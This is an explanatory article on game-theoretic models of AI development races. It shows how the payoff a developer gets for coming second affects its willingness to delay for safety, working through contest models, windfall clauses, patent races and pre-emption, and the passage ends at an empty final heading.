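# Second-place payoffs and the cost of arriving late in AI races

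## What a race model is and how it prices a late arrival

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of several parties who are each trying to build the same technology first. Economists developed the early versions around 1980 for firms competing over research and patents. Researchers on AI risk later adapted them to companies and states that develop advanced AI, and added the danger that the technology itself may cause a catastrophe, which is more likely when work is hurried. A developer in such a model can reduce the danger by taking more time, but how much time it is willing to take depends on what it loses if a rival finishes first.

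Company heads describe their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Both men were discussing a collective pause. A developer that slows down alone risks coming second, so whether slowing down makes sense for it depends partly on what second place is worth.

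### The parts of the model

The players are developers, which may be companies, laboratories or states, and many models have just two. Each developer's arrival date is when it finishes or deploys the system they are racing to build. The first to arrive is the leader and wins a prize, and the one that arrives after it is the follower. There is also some chance of a catastrophe, which modellers usually assume wipes out every developer's payoff, including the payoffs of those that did nothing to cause it.

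Each developer then chooses between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its level of precautions, and more precautions lower its chance of finishing first. In other models, developers choose when to stop or how much computing power to put into research. It is often easiest to think of this as a choice about time. A safety delay is the time a developer adds before training, deployment or release to lower risk, while its rivals keep to their own schedules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts willingness to delay in this way as part of responsible development, along with safety testing and readiness to abandon a project that does not meet a high standard.

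Keeping the rivals' dates fixed is a useful first step because it isolates what one developer gives up by waiting. In reality, rivals react, for example by pre-empting, which means moving earlier than they would alone to stop someone else from moving first.

The finish line is a simplification too. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other and nobody finishes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in roughly this situation. Each firm earns profit at every moment, more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. The follower keeps earning until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

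### What the second developer receives

A developer receives the first prize, V1, if it arrives first and the second-place payoff, V2, if a rival does, in both cases provided that no catastrophe follows. The payoff ratio, ρ, is V2 divided by V1. A ratio of 0 means winner-take-all, and a ratio of 1 means the order of arrival does not matter. Some modellers instead use enmity, e = 1 − ρ, which measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely.

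Askell and colleagues give the plainest definition of a race: each company values second place less than first, third less than second, and so on. They call this a "winner takes more" race. This assumption is much weaker than winner-take-all because it requires only that ρ be below 1, so second place could still be worth 95% of first.

In a perpetual race, the ratio of the follower's profit to the leader's depends on how far behind the follower is. In the profit formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. A follower with a capability gap of G therefore earns the leader's profit multiplied by e^(−(α + β)G). For illustration, if the two rates add up to 0.1 for each month of full-speed development, a follower six months behind earns about 55% of the leader's profit, and one a year behind earns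 about 30%. A single value of ρ thus represents the ratio at a typical gap.

Second place can pay in at least three ways.

The most familiar second-place payoff is market share. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a fixed benefit from the AI market in proportion to their development speed. A team half as fast as its rival gets one third of the benefit and the rival gets two thirds, so ρ is 0.5 for this part of the payoff. Whether real markets behave like this depends partly on multi-homing, which means using several competing providers at the same time. Customers who do this can add the follower's product without giving up the leader's. However, Askell and colleagues note that patents, secrecy, switching costs, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent can help a leader keep its market.

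Second place can also be valuable because a follower may catch up at low cost, reaching the leader's earlier level through its own research, imitation or published work. A follower can free-ride on the leader's research spending, and it enters the market knowing more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds espionage, independent discovery and the spread of the technology as reasons why a leader may fail to keep its advantage to itself. Askell and colleagues acknowledge an argument in the business literature that late-mover advantages often outweigh first-mover ones. If that held for AI, ρ would be above 1 and companies would have little commercial reason to hurry. They instead analyse what they call more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

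The last kind of second-place payoff is security from the winner, which matters most when the developers are states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so ρ equals 1 − W. The loser does worst when the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A country might do well commercially, with a thriving AI industry and a large share of the world market, and still be vulnerable to domination by the winner.

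### The price of arriving late

Write p for the chance that a developer arrives first, and S for the chance that no catastrophe happens. The basic expression is then:

expected payoff = S × [p·V1 + (1 − p)·V2]

The part in brackets is older than AI races. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used it for workers competing for a winner's and a loser's prize, and subtracted the cost of their effort. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) contains the whole expression for n equally placed teams, each with a 1/n chance of winning. (A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to share exceptionally large profits.) With three such teams and a ρ of 0.5, each team's expected payoff is two thirds of the first prize times the chance of safety.

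The bracket can be rewritten as V2 + p·(V1 − V2). A developer that avoids catastrophe gets the second-place payoff, V2, plus a chance p of the difference between the two payoffs. Arriving late puts only that difference at risk. A delay therefore lowers the developer's expected payoff by the fall in p times (V1 − V2), multiplied by the original chance of no catastrophe. It also raises the expected payoff by the rise in S times the value of the bracket after the delay.

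Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of arriving first and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. It is considering a safety delay that would cut those chances to 45% and 5%. The prize for arriving first is worth 100.

| Payoff ratio ρ | Payoff without delay | Payoff with delay | Lost through lower p | Gained through survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 42.75 | 13.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 68.9 | 6.75 | 3.6 |
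| 0.8 | 82.8 | 84.55 | 2.7 | 4.45 |

Every row has the same delay and the same gain in world safety. In a winner-take-all race, the delay reduces the developer's expected payoff by about a fifth. At ρ = 0.8, it slightly increases that payoff, even without any altruism. The developer breaks even near ρ = 0.69.

A higher second-place payoff makes losing the race hurt less. It also makes survival worth more, because a developer that expects a payoff in either position has more to lose from a catastrophe. The AI case differs in this respect from the labour tournament, where Lazear and Rosen find that effort depends on the spread between the prizes, while their level affects only whether anybody enters. Adding the same amount to both prizes therefore doesn't change how hard the contestants in a labour tournament try, but with a shared catastrophe it can make waiting worthwhile. If 300 is added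 to both prizes in the winner-take-all row, they become 400 and 300. The delay still loses 13.5 through the lower chance of arriving first, but it now gains 17.25 through survival, so the developer does better by waiting.

The expression overstates the case for delay in one respect, because it uses a single chance of catastrophe that falls when one developer takes more care. In many models the danger comes from whoever arrives first, and a careful developer that loses the race has no control over the winner's precautions. Suppose the delay lowers the risk from 10% to 5% only when the delaying developer wins, and the risk stays at 10% when the rival wins. The break-even ratio then rises from 0.69 to about 0.83. In the extreme case, the developer's caution has no effect on the overall risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point for a winner-take-all race,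 showing that waiting gives the follower no protection if it faces the same probability of total loss whatever it does.

The expression also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and market pressure make those firms bear more of the cost of their own failures. In the terms used here, a careless winner in such an industry does not collect the full V1.

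### What the evidence has to supply

To apply the expression to a real developer, one needs to know ρ, how much a month's delay changes p, and how much risk that month removes. ρ and the change in p give the monthly cost of delay, which is the share of its expected payoff that a developer loses by arriving one month later, with rivals' dates fixed and any reduction in risk left out. If the delay in the example lasts five months and its effects build up evenly, p falls by three points a month. The cost of delay in the first month is then 5% if ρ is 0, about 1.9% if ρ is 0.5, and about 0.7% if ρ is 0.8. The same month raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of about 1.1%. The developer should wait if that increase exceeds the monthly cost of delay.

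Contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly a month's head start raises the odds of winning the first prize. People often confuse it with the payoff ratio, ρ. Both can make a developer hurry, and "winner-take-all" can describe either. The phrase may mean that the loser gets nothing, which is a claim about ρ, or that whoever is slightly ahead almost certainly wins, which is a claim about κ. A lottery with one jackpot, for example, has a ρ of 0 but no sensitivity to speed, since buying a ticket early does not improve the odds.

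An observer who saw only how hard developers were racing could not tell a race with a good second-place payoff from a winner-take-all race in which delay lowers p less. In the example at ρ = 0.5, the delay costs 6.75 because p falls by 15 points and half the first prize is at stake. The same delay would also cost 6.75 in a winner-take-all race if it lowered p by only 7.5 points. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) faces this problem when it fits a model to an assumed pace of racing, since the pace determines only the product of contest sensitivity and the prize's share of the industry's value. The two races still lead to different predictions about safety, because the developer gains 3.6 through survival in the race with the better second-place payoff and 2.6 in the winner-take-all race.

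Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of p. Suppose a company launches six months late and goes on to lead the market. If p is the chance of arriving first, the company came second and second place paid very well, so the case is evidence for a high ρ. If p is the chance of winning the commercial prize, as Gan defines it, the company won, and the case suggests a low κ. Either account can be right, but counting the same comeback as evidence for both would understate the harm of arriving late.

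## Contest models in which the loser keeps part of the prize

The payoff expression above takes the chance of arriving first and the chance of catastrophe as given. In a contest model, both result from the teams' choices. Each team gives up safety for speed, expecting its rivals to do the same, until giving up more would no longer raise its expected payoff. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The modeller can then change only the second-place payoff and see how much safety the teams choose.

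### Racing to the precipice

Most of the later models in this section build on or respond to the one that Armstrong and colleagues circulated in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In that model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, its own safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that probability.

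A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The payoff ratio ρ is therefore 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s, which is the second-place payoff times the chance that the leader's AI is safe. To win instead, it has to make up the capability gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Winning pays 1 with that probability. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader whenever

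s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ/e is above 1. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives the runner-up's safety level in this equilibrium as (1 − e)Δ/e. This makes the two scores equal, so if the leader took any more care, it would lose the race to a less careful rival.

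With a capability lead of 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

| Enmity e | Payoff ratio ρ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The first prize is 1 in every row, but the leader's expected payoff rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom because its rival has less reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in Δ/e comes from the runner-up's decision, so a leader that would be content with second place is still under pressure if its rival would not be.

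Full safety requires a larger second-place payoff when the lead is smaller. The payoff ratio ρ must be at least 1 − Δ, where Δ is the lead, so a lead of 0.05 requires a ρ of at least 0.95. In a dead heat, the teams take no precautions unless ρ is exactly 1. This result comes from the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team in that case cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team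 would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). In both formulas, lower enmity means more safety, up to the maximum of 1.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, averaged over all the capabilities that chance might produce:

| Payoff ratio ρ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
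|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The second-place payoff reduces risk in every column, but it does so least when teams know only their own capability. In that case, as ρ rises, all teams take more care and their scores get closer together. A team that cuts safety slightly then overtakes more of its possible rivals, which partly offsets the effect of the smaller gain from winning.

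### Enmity and the windfall clause

Armstrong and colleagues meant e to represent hostility, and they suggest lowering it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But only 1 − e enters the equations, so a firm that detests its rival but expects a decent share of the market afterwards can have the same e as a friendly firm that expects to go bankrupt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes this broader reading, in which a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. Money can therefore partly replace trust as a way to lower e.

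Under the clause, the winner gives a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. Firms may value such gifts less than profits of their own, and the shortfall is a second kind of enmity, e_w. If firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, e_w is 0.2. The first prize becomes 1 − τ·e_w. The loser's payoff becomes (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_w), because it cares about the donated part as much as the winner does. The race then proceeds as if enmity were

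e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_w).

In the middle row of the first table, the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If firms value a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar of their own profit, and the winner must give away half its profits, the first prize falls from 1 to 0.9 and the second-place payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.65. This raises the payoff ratio from 0.5 to 0.72 and the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to about 0.47. A pledge to give away about 65% of profits produces full safety and leaves the leader with 0.87.

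*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety also maximises the leader's payoff, as long as e_w is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without the clause. In the example the limit is about 0.71, so the leader would still sign if it valued donations at only 30% of its own profits. A leader that is already fully safe has no reason to sign, since it would give away profits and gain nothing. Firms that don't yet know who will lead can be harder to persuade. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, they gain from pledging everything only if e_w is below about 0.4. That limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because each firm then has more to gain from safety.

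A firm also benefits from its rivals' pledges without making one itself, so in this design the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Enforcement is probably the proposal's weakest point, since the loser's payoff depends on the winner keeping its promise. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits may have become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

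### Income earned before the finish

A losing team may also earn money during the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an idealised race of W development steps. In each round the teams divide a benefit b from their intermediate products in proportion to their speed. The first to complete every step wins a much larger prize, B. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c each round for its precautions. An unsafe team moves faster and pays nothing, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be caught in any round, and then it earns no benefit that round and a safe rival takes all of b. A safe team that faces an unsafe one never wins B, but it keeps its share of b.

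In one of their examples, b is 4, c is 1, B is 10,000 and the unsafe team is one and a half times as fast. If nobody catches the unsafe team, the safe team gets 40% of b minus the cost of its precautions, or 0.6 a round. The unsafe team gets 2.4 a round from the market, plus the final prize divided by the number of rounds it took to win. In a race of 100 steps, the prize adds 150 a round, so ρ is about 0.004 before any setback. In a race of a million steps, it adds only 0.015, and ρ is about 0.25.

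The important comparison is therefore between b and B/W, the final prize per step. Han and colleagues call the regime early when B/W is much larger than b and late when it is much smaller. With their numbers, b and B/W are equal at 2,500 steps.

In the model, teams copy whichever strategy has been earning more. In the early regime, the per-round benefit is too small to matter. A safe team gets half of the prize B against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets all of B against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and the unsafe team gets it sooner. Safety therefore spreads only if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × speed), which is 78% in the example. As a group, the teams would do better by all being safe once that probability passes 33%, so between 33% and 78% competition pushes them into a choice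 that leaves them all worse off.

Safe strategies do much better in the late regime, but a large b isn't enough by itself to give them the advantage, because the unsafe team also takes the larger share of b. Without monitoring, a team that is always safe needs a setback probability above 64% to have the advantage. A conditional team, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, needs only 25%, because a long race gives it time to retaliate. With monitoring that has a 50% chance of catching an unsafe team in each round, the safe team earns 1.8 a round and its rival earns 1.2, so ρ is above 1 and the always-safe strategy has the advantage even with no setbacks.

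Han and colleagues conclude that in the late regime regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking, because teams can be too cautious when setbacks are rare. However, they measure welfare only by the teams' own payoffs, so the conclusion does not extend to a catastrophe that also harms everyone else.

The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* reruns the game on networks and finds much less unsafe development when a few teams have many rivals and most have few than when every team competes with every other.

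### How decisive a small lead is

Emery and colleagues, in a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They argue that luck and unforeseen discoveries also affect who finishes first. In their two-team model, a higher score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. With m = 10, a score lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning. With m = 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite. Decisiveness corresponds to contest sensitivity, κ, and the model keeps it separate from the payoff ratio.

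In this model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. At m = 10, they choose safety of 0.2 if ρ is 0, 0.4 if ρ is 0.5, and full safety if ρ is 0.8, so an even race no longer rules out safety. Halving decisiveness has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. A second-place payoff that is adequate in a noisy race can therefore be far too small in a decisive one. At m = 40, for example, a ρ of 0.8 yields safety of only 0.25.

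Emery and colleagues find that, under most parameter values, making a race more decisive (raising m) increases risk or leaves it unchanged. They prove that risk always rises with m, unless risk is zero, when teams know only their own capability or know no team's capability, including their own. When every team knows all teams' capabilities, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one in which scores barely matter. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply with m, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

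The right value of m for AI is an open question. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race would be decisive if progress came mostly from scaling up computing power with known algorithms, since the current gap in resources would then matter a lot. It would be less decisive if researchers still had to search among many possible approaches.

When a model also lets the loser's AI contribute to the risk, a team that expects to lose has a reason to make its own system safe only if it will receive something when the rival wins. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and both teams' precautions count equally, equilibrium safety is lower than in a race where only the winner's precautions count. It is half as high with no second-place payoff (ρ = 0) and three quarters as high at ρ = 0.5. This holds if safety in the winner-only race is below the maximum.

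### When a second prize adds to the danger

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a loser collects 1 − e however little it works, so raising that payoff can only make the race less intense. A prize that teams have to work for may intensify it. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model teams that invest in the search for a dominant AI system. To get a team's chance of finding it, they divide the team's investment by the sum of all teams' investment and a measure of difficulty, then multiply the result by a ceiling set by the team's technology. Each team tries to maximize this chance without expecting to lose money. Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an advanced system that falls short of the dominant one.

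Suppose a lone team's chance of finding the dominant system has a ceiling of 50%, the difficulty is 1, each unit of investment costs a quarter of the main prize, and there is no intermediate prize. The team invests 1 unit and has a 25% chance of success. If there is also an intermediate prize worth half the main one, again with a ceiling of 50%, the team can afford to invest 2 units, and its chance of finding the dominant system rises to 33%. (Naudé and Dimitri are right that the chance rises, but their printed formula would put it at 50%, the ceiling, which no finite investment can reach.) The extra prize can also start a race that would not otherwise happen. If each unit cost 0.6 of the main prize, a team would invest only if there were an intermediate prize.

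Naudé and Dimitri recommend such prizes anyway because they expect more investment to raise the quality of the research, but they accept that a higher chance of discovery makes public control more urgent. Their model has no safety variable, so it doesn't support the idea that better-funded research is safer. Their prize rewards effort towards the technology, so a team can win it even when no rival has succeeded, whereas a second-place payoff (V2) compensates a team for a rival's success.

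A second prize could also attract more teams. Naudé and Dimitri write at one point that an intermediate prize means more competitors and at another that it may reduce the number of teams that can afford to compete. In their formal result, with or without the prize, only the team with the best combination of technology and cost invests, unless several teams tie.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the effect of a second-place payoff on entry depends on whether a team must enter to receive it. Suppose entry costs 20% of the first prize, all entrants have equal chances, and there are no disasters. A winner-take-all race then has room for five teams. If the losers can divide a market worth half the first prize, there is room for seven. But some second-place payoffs also go to bystanders. A country that a safe winner would leave alone may be just as secure if it never joined the race. If every loser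 and bystander receives half the first prize, a team that enters gains only the chance of winning the other half, and there is room for two teams.

The models disagree about whether extra teams add risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that they always do when everyone knows all the capabilities. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams shrinks the lead and makes the leader less careful. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. That equals the risk in a two-team winner-take-all race, so the three extra teams cancel the whole benefit of raising ρ from 0 to 0.5. Han and colleagues get a similar result in the early regime, where one unsafe team can take B from all the safe ones. With five teams, the setback probability at which safety spreads rises from 78% to 94%.

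However, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and a large field rarely has a weak winner. At ρ = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8; at μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a different kind of race. Each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its version of the technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A stricter player can match them without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players choose equally loose restrictions.

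A winner in this model receives π, a loser 0, and everyone −1 after a catastrophe. Although the loser gets nothing, it has survived, and that is worth something. If one counts from catastrophe as zero, the winner has 1 + π and the loser 1, so ρ is 1/(1 + π). A given level of restriction can hold only if the pressure to loosen does not exceed the proportional loss in the chance of survival. In terms of ρ, Polborn's expression for that pressure is

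responsiveness × (N − 1)(1 − ρ) / [N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)],

where responsiveness measures how strongly a more powerful technology improves the odds of winning. The table sets it to 1 and shows the pressure next to the chance of disaster when all capabilities are public and lie between 0 and 1.

| Payoff ratio ρ | Armstrong and colleagues: disaster, 2 teams | Disaster, 5 teams | Polborn: pressure, 2 players | Pressure, 5 players |
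|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 83% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 39% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In both models, a higher ρ makes the race safer when the number of competitors stays the same, and extra competitors make it more dangerous when ρ is 0. The models differ when losing and surviving is worth a good deal. Polborn argues that a contest between two players is then the most reckless if the prize is relatively small, because with more players each one is less likely to change the winner by loosening its restrictions a little. His expression implies that two players are worse than three only if π is below 1, which means that ρ is above 0.5. In general, the pressure peaks at about 1 + 1/√ρ players, or roughly four when ρ is 0.1. His abstract overstates the result by describing extra players as reducing recklessness without the condition on the size of the prize.

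The disagreement also arises because adding a team has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in capability, and a newcomer tends to narrow the lead. In Polborn's model, all players are equally capable, so there is no lead to narrow. But they can differ in how much they value winning, and the player most eager to win determines which levels of restriction can last. His result about the number of players therefore assumes that a newcomer is no more eager to win than the most eager existing player. If a better second prize attracts a developer that cares less about survival than the others do, the race can become more dangerous even in his model.

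## Models of timing: patent races, imitation and early deployment

The contest models represent time only through the precautions a team gives up. Economists who study patents and new products include dates explicitly in their models. In these models, a developer chooses how fast to work or when to launch, and the modeller can calculate how much a delay reduces the developer's payoff.

### A race with random discovery

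*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms whose research spending gives them a constant chance of success per unit of time, known as a hazard rate. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm working alone takes two years on average to succeed. Past work doesn't improve a firm's chances, so a firm that has searched for three years without success is no more likely to succeed next month than one that starts today and spends the same amount.

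Loury's firms compete for a patent, so the loser gets nothing, but it is easy to add a second prize. Let h1 and h2 be the hazard rates of two firms, and let r be the interest rate at which they discount later income. Firm 1 receives V1 if it succeeds first, or V2 on the day its rival does. Before research costs, its expected payoff is

(h1·V1 + h2·V2) / (r + h1 + h2).

The gain from a small increase in h1, per unit of increase, is the derivative of this expression:

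[r·V1 + h2·(V1 − V2)] / (r + h1 + h2)².

The numerator has two parts. The first, r·V1, is a year's interest on the first prize. The firm gains this interest by having the prize sooner, even without a rival. The second is the rival's hazard rate multiplied by what the firm loses if the rival succeeds. Only the second part depends on the second-place payoff.

Suppose the interest rate is 3%, both hazard rates are 0.5 a year and the first prize is 100.

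| V2 | Payoff ratio ρ | Having the prize sooner | Threat from the rival | Total | Monthly cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 53 | 4.3% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 3 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.1% |

The last column shows the firm's loss if it stops work for one month while its rival continues. This loss is proportional to the same numerator, so a second prize worth three quarters of the first reduces it by about five sixths. The hazard rates are invented, and a slower rival would make the results in the winner-take-all row less severe. Even at ρ = 1, the firm has some reason to hurry because it would rather have 100 this year than next year.

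Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, solved a model of a race with prizes for both the innovator and its imitators, in which firms can change their effort over time. She kept the present value of each prize the same whatever the date of discovery, which removes the r·V1 term and leaves the threat from rivals as the reason to hurry. All firms abandon the project at a deadline, and a higher payoff for imitators lowers every firm's effort at every date before it. With no deadline, effort in her formula is proportional to V1 − V2, so firms work half as hard at ρ = 0.5 as in a winner-take-all race, and not at all at ρ = 1.

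The second-place payoff has less effect when there is a deadline. Suppose there are two firms, the first prize is 1, a unit of effort produces a hazard rate of 1 a year, and interest is negligible. The table gives each firm's effort at the start.

| Payoff ratio ρ | Ten years to the deadline | One year to the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

A firm can collect the second prize only if a rival succeeds. Reinganum points out that if a firm only waits to imitate, it may find that nobody has succeeded by the deadline. If AI developers all expected their funding to run out at about the same time, they might race hard even if second place paid well.

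The second prize also changes how firms respond to extra rivals. With a perfect patent, Reinganum finds that each firm works harder as rivals join. Loury had found the opposite, because his firms pay their whole research cost at the start. Lee and Wilde, whose result Reinganum describes, reversed his finding by letting firms stop paying once somebody wins. If imitators share the market, more rivals also mean smaller shares. In one of Reinganum's examples, the innovator and its imitators each earn 44% of the patent's value with two firms and 25% with three, and each firm's effort falls as more join.

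### When copying pays better than leading

The second-place payoff can exceed the first prize. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, study two firms in a market where the loser may copy the winner's discovery or buy a licence to use it, and so may benefit from having lost. They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

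When V2 is above V1, the threat term in the patent-race formula turns negative because the firm now benefits from a rival's success. The firm still gains from working faster until the threat term cancels out r·V1, which happens when ρ reaches 1 + r/h2. With the numbers above, that threshold is 1.06. If the rival's hazard rate is only 0.05, the threshold is 1.6, because the firm would wait twenty years on average for something to copy. Second place must therefore be worth noticeably more than first before a firm stops work, especially if its rival is slow.

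Such a payoff is possible because an innovator bears costs that an imitator avoids. Suppose a new product will sell for ten years. A firm earns 24 a year alone in the market and 10 a year when sharing it. The first firm spends 60 on development and has the market to itself for one year before the second firm releases a copy. Ignoring interest, the first firm makes 24 + 90 − 60 = 54, and the second makes 90 minus the cost of copying. If copying costs 60, ρ is about 0.56 and each firm wants to go first. If it costs 10, ρ is about 1.48 and each would rather follow. The two firms make the same profit when copying costs 36.

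Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019), in *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, model two firms in a market whose size changes unpredictably. They find a critical copying cost well below which the firms fight a war of attrition, each delaying in the hope that the other will pay for the innovation. When copying costs much more than this, each firm tries to pre-empt the other. The firms' combined expected profit is highest at the critical cost, where neither gains by hurrying or holding back. Fast growth and high volatility make waiting more likely because they raise the value of keeping an investment decision open.

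Research on medicines, which Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite, fits this account. Wagner and Wakeman found that drugs reached the market sooner when inventing around their patents would have cost rivals more. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman found, over a broad sample of countries, that new drugs are introduced substantially faster where patent protection is more extensive. But patents raise V1 as well as lowering V2, so we cannot tell from these findings how much of the speed comes from a poor second-place payoff.

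Patent law usually treats delay as a harm because the public has to wait for the product. With a dangerous technology, delay may benefit the public, and any delay caused by cheap copying would then be a benefit that models of ordinary products leave out. However, cheap copying would also give more people access to the technology.

### Pre-emption and rent equalization

In patent race models, luck determines which firm comes first. If firms can instead choose their launch dates, a rival can always choose an earlier one.

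Suppose the best month to launch a product is month 24. The firm that launches first gets 100 if it launches then, and 5 less for each month earlier. The other firm gets 40 no matter when the first one launches. If one firm plans to launch in month 24, its rival can launch in month 23 and get 95 instead of 40. The first firm then does better by launching in month 22, and so on back to month 12, when the leader also gets 40 and neither firm gains by launching earlier.

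Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of pre-emption equalizes the payoffs from leading and following. The leader's advantage disappears because the firms launch too early in trying to get it. In the example, they waste 60 of the 100 that a well-timed launch would have earned. The second-place payoff therefore sets the leader's payoff as well as the follower's. If it were 75, the first launch would come in month 19, and both firms would get 75. If it were 0, the first launch would come in month 4, and both would get nothing.

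Fudenberg and Tirole also show that this equality doesn't generally hold for more than two firms. If the gain from pre-empting is small enough, two firms can both adopt late, at the time that is best for them jointly. In the example, if a joint launch in month 24 gave each firm 96, neither would want to launch alone in month 23 for 95.

A head start can also end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models firms that build up experience, so past work counts, unlike in Loury's race. If both firms would make losses by competing all the way to a discovery, an arbitrarily small head start keeps the follower out. The leader then faces no threat from a rival, so in the winner-take-all row of the first table, h2 would fall to 0 and the leader's incentive to work faster would drop from 53 to 3. High contest sensitivity can therefore produce a frantic start, after which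 the leader works at a fairly relaxed pace. But a follower that can leapfrog the leader has a reason to stay in the race.

### Tan's deployment game

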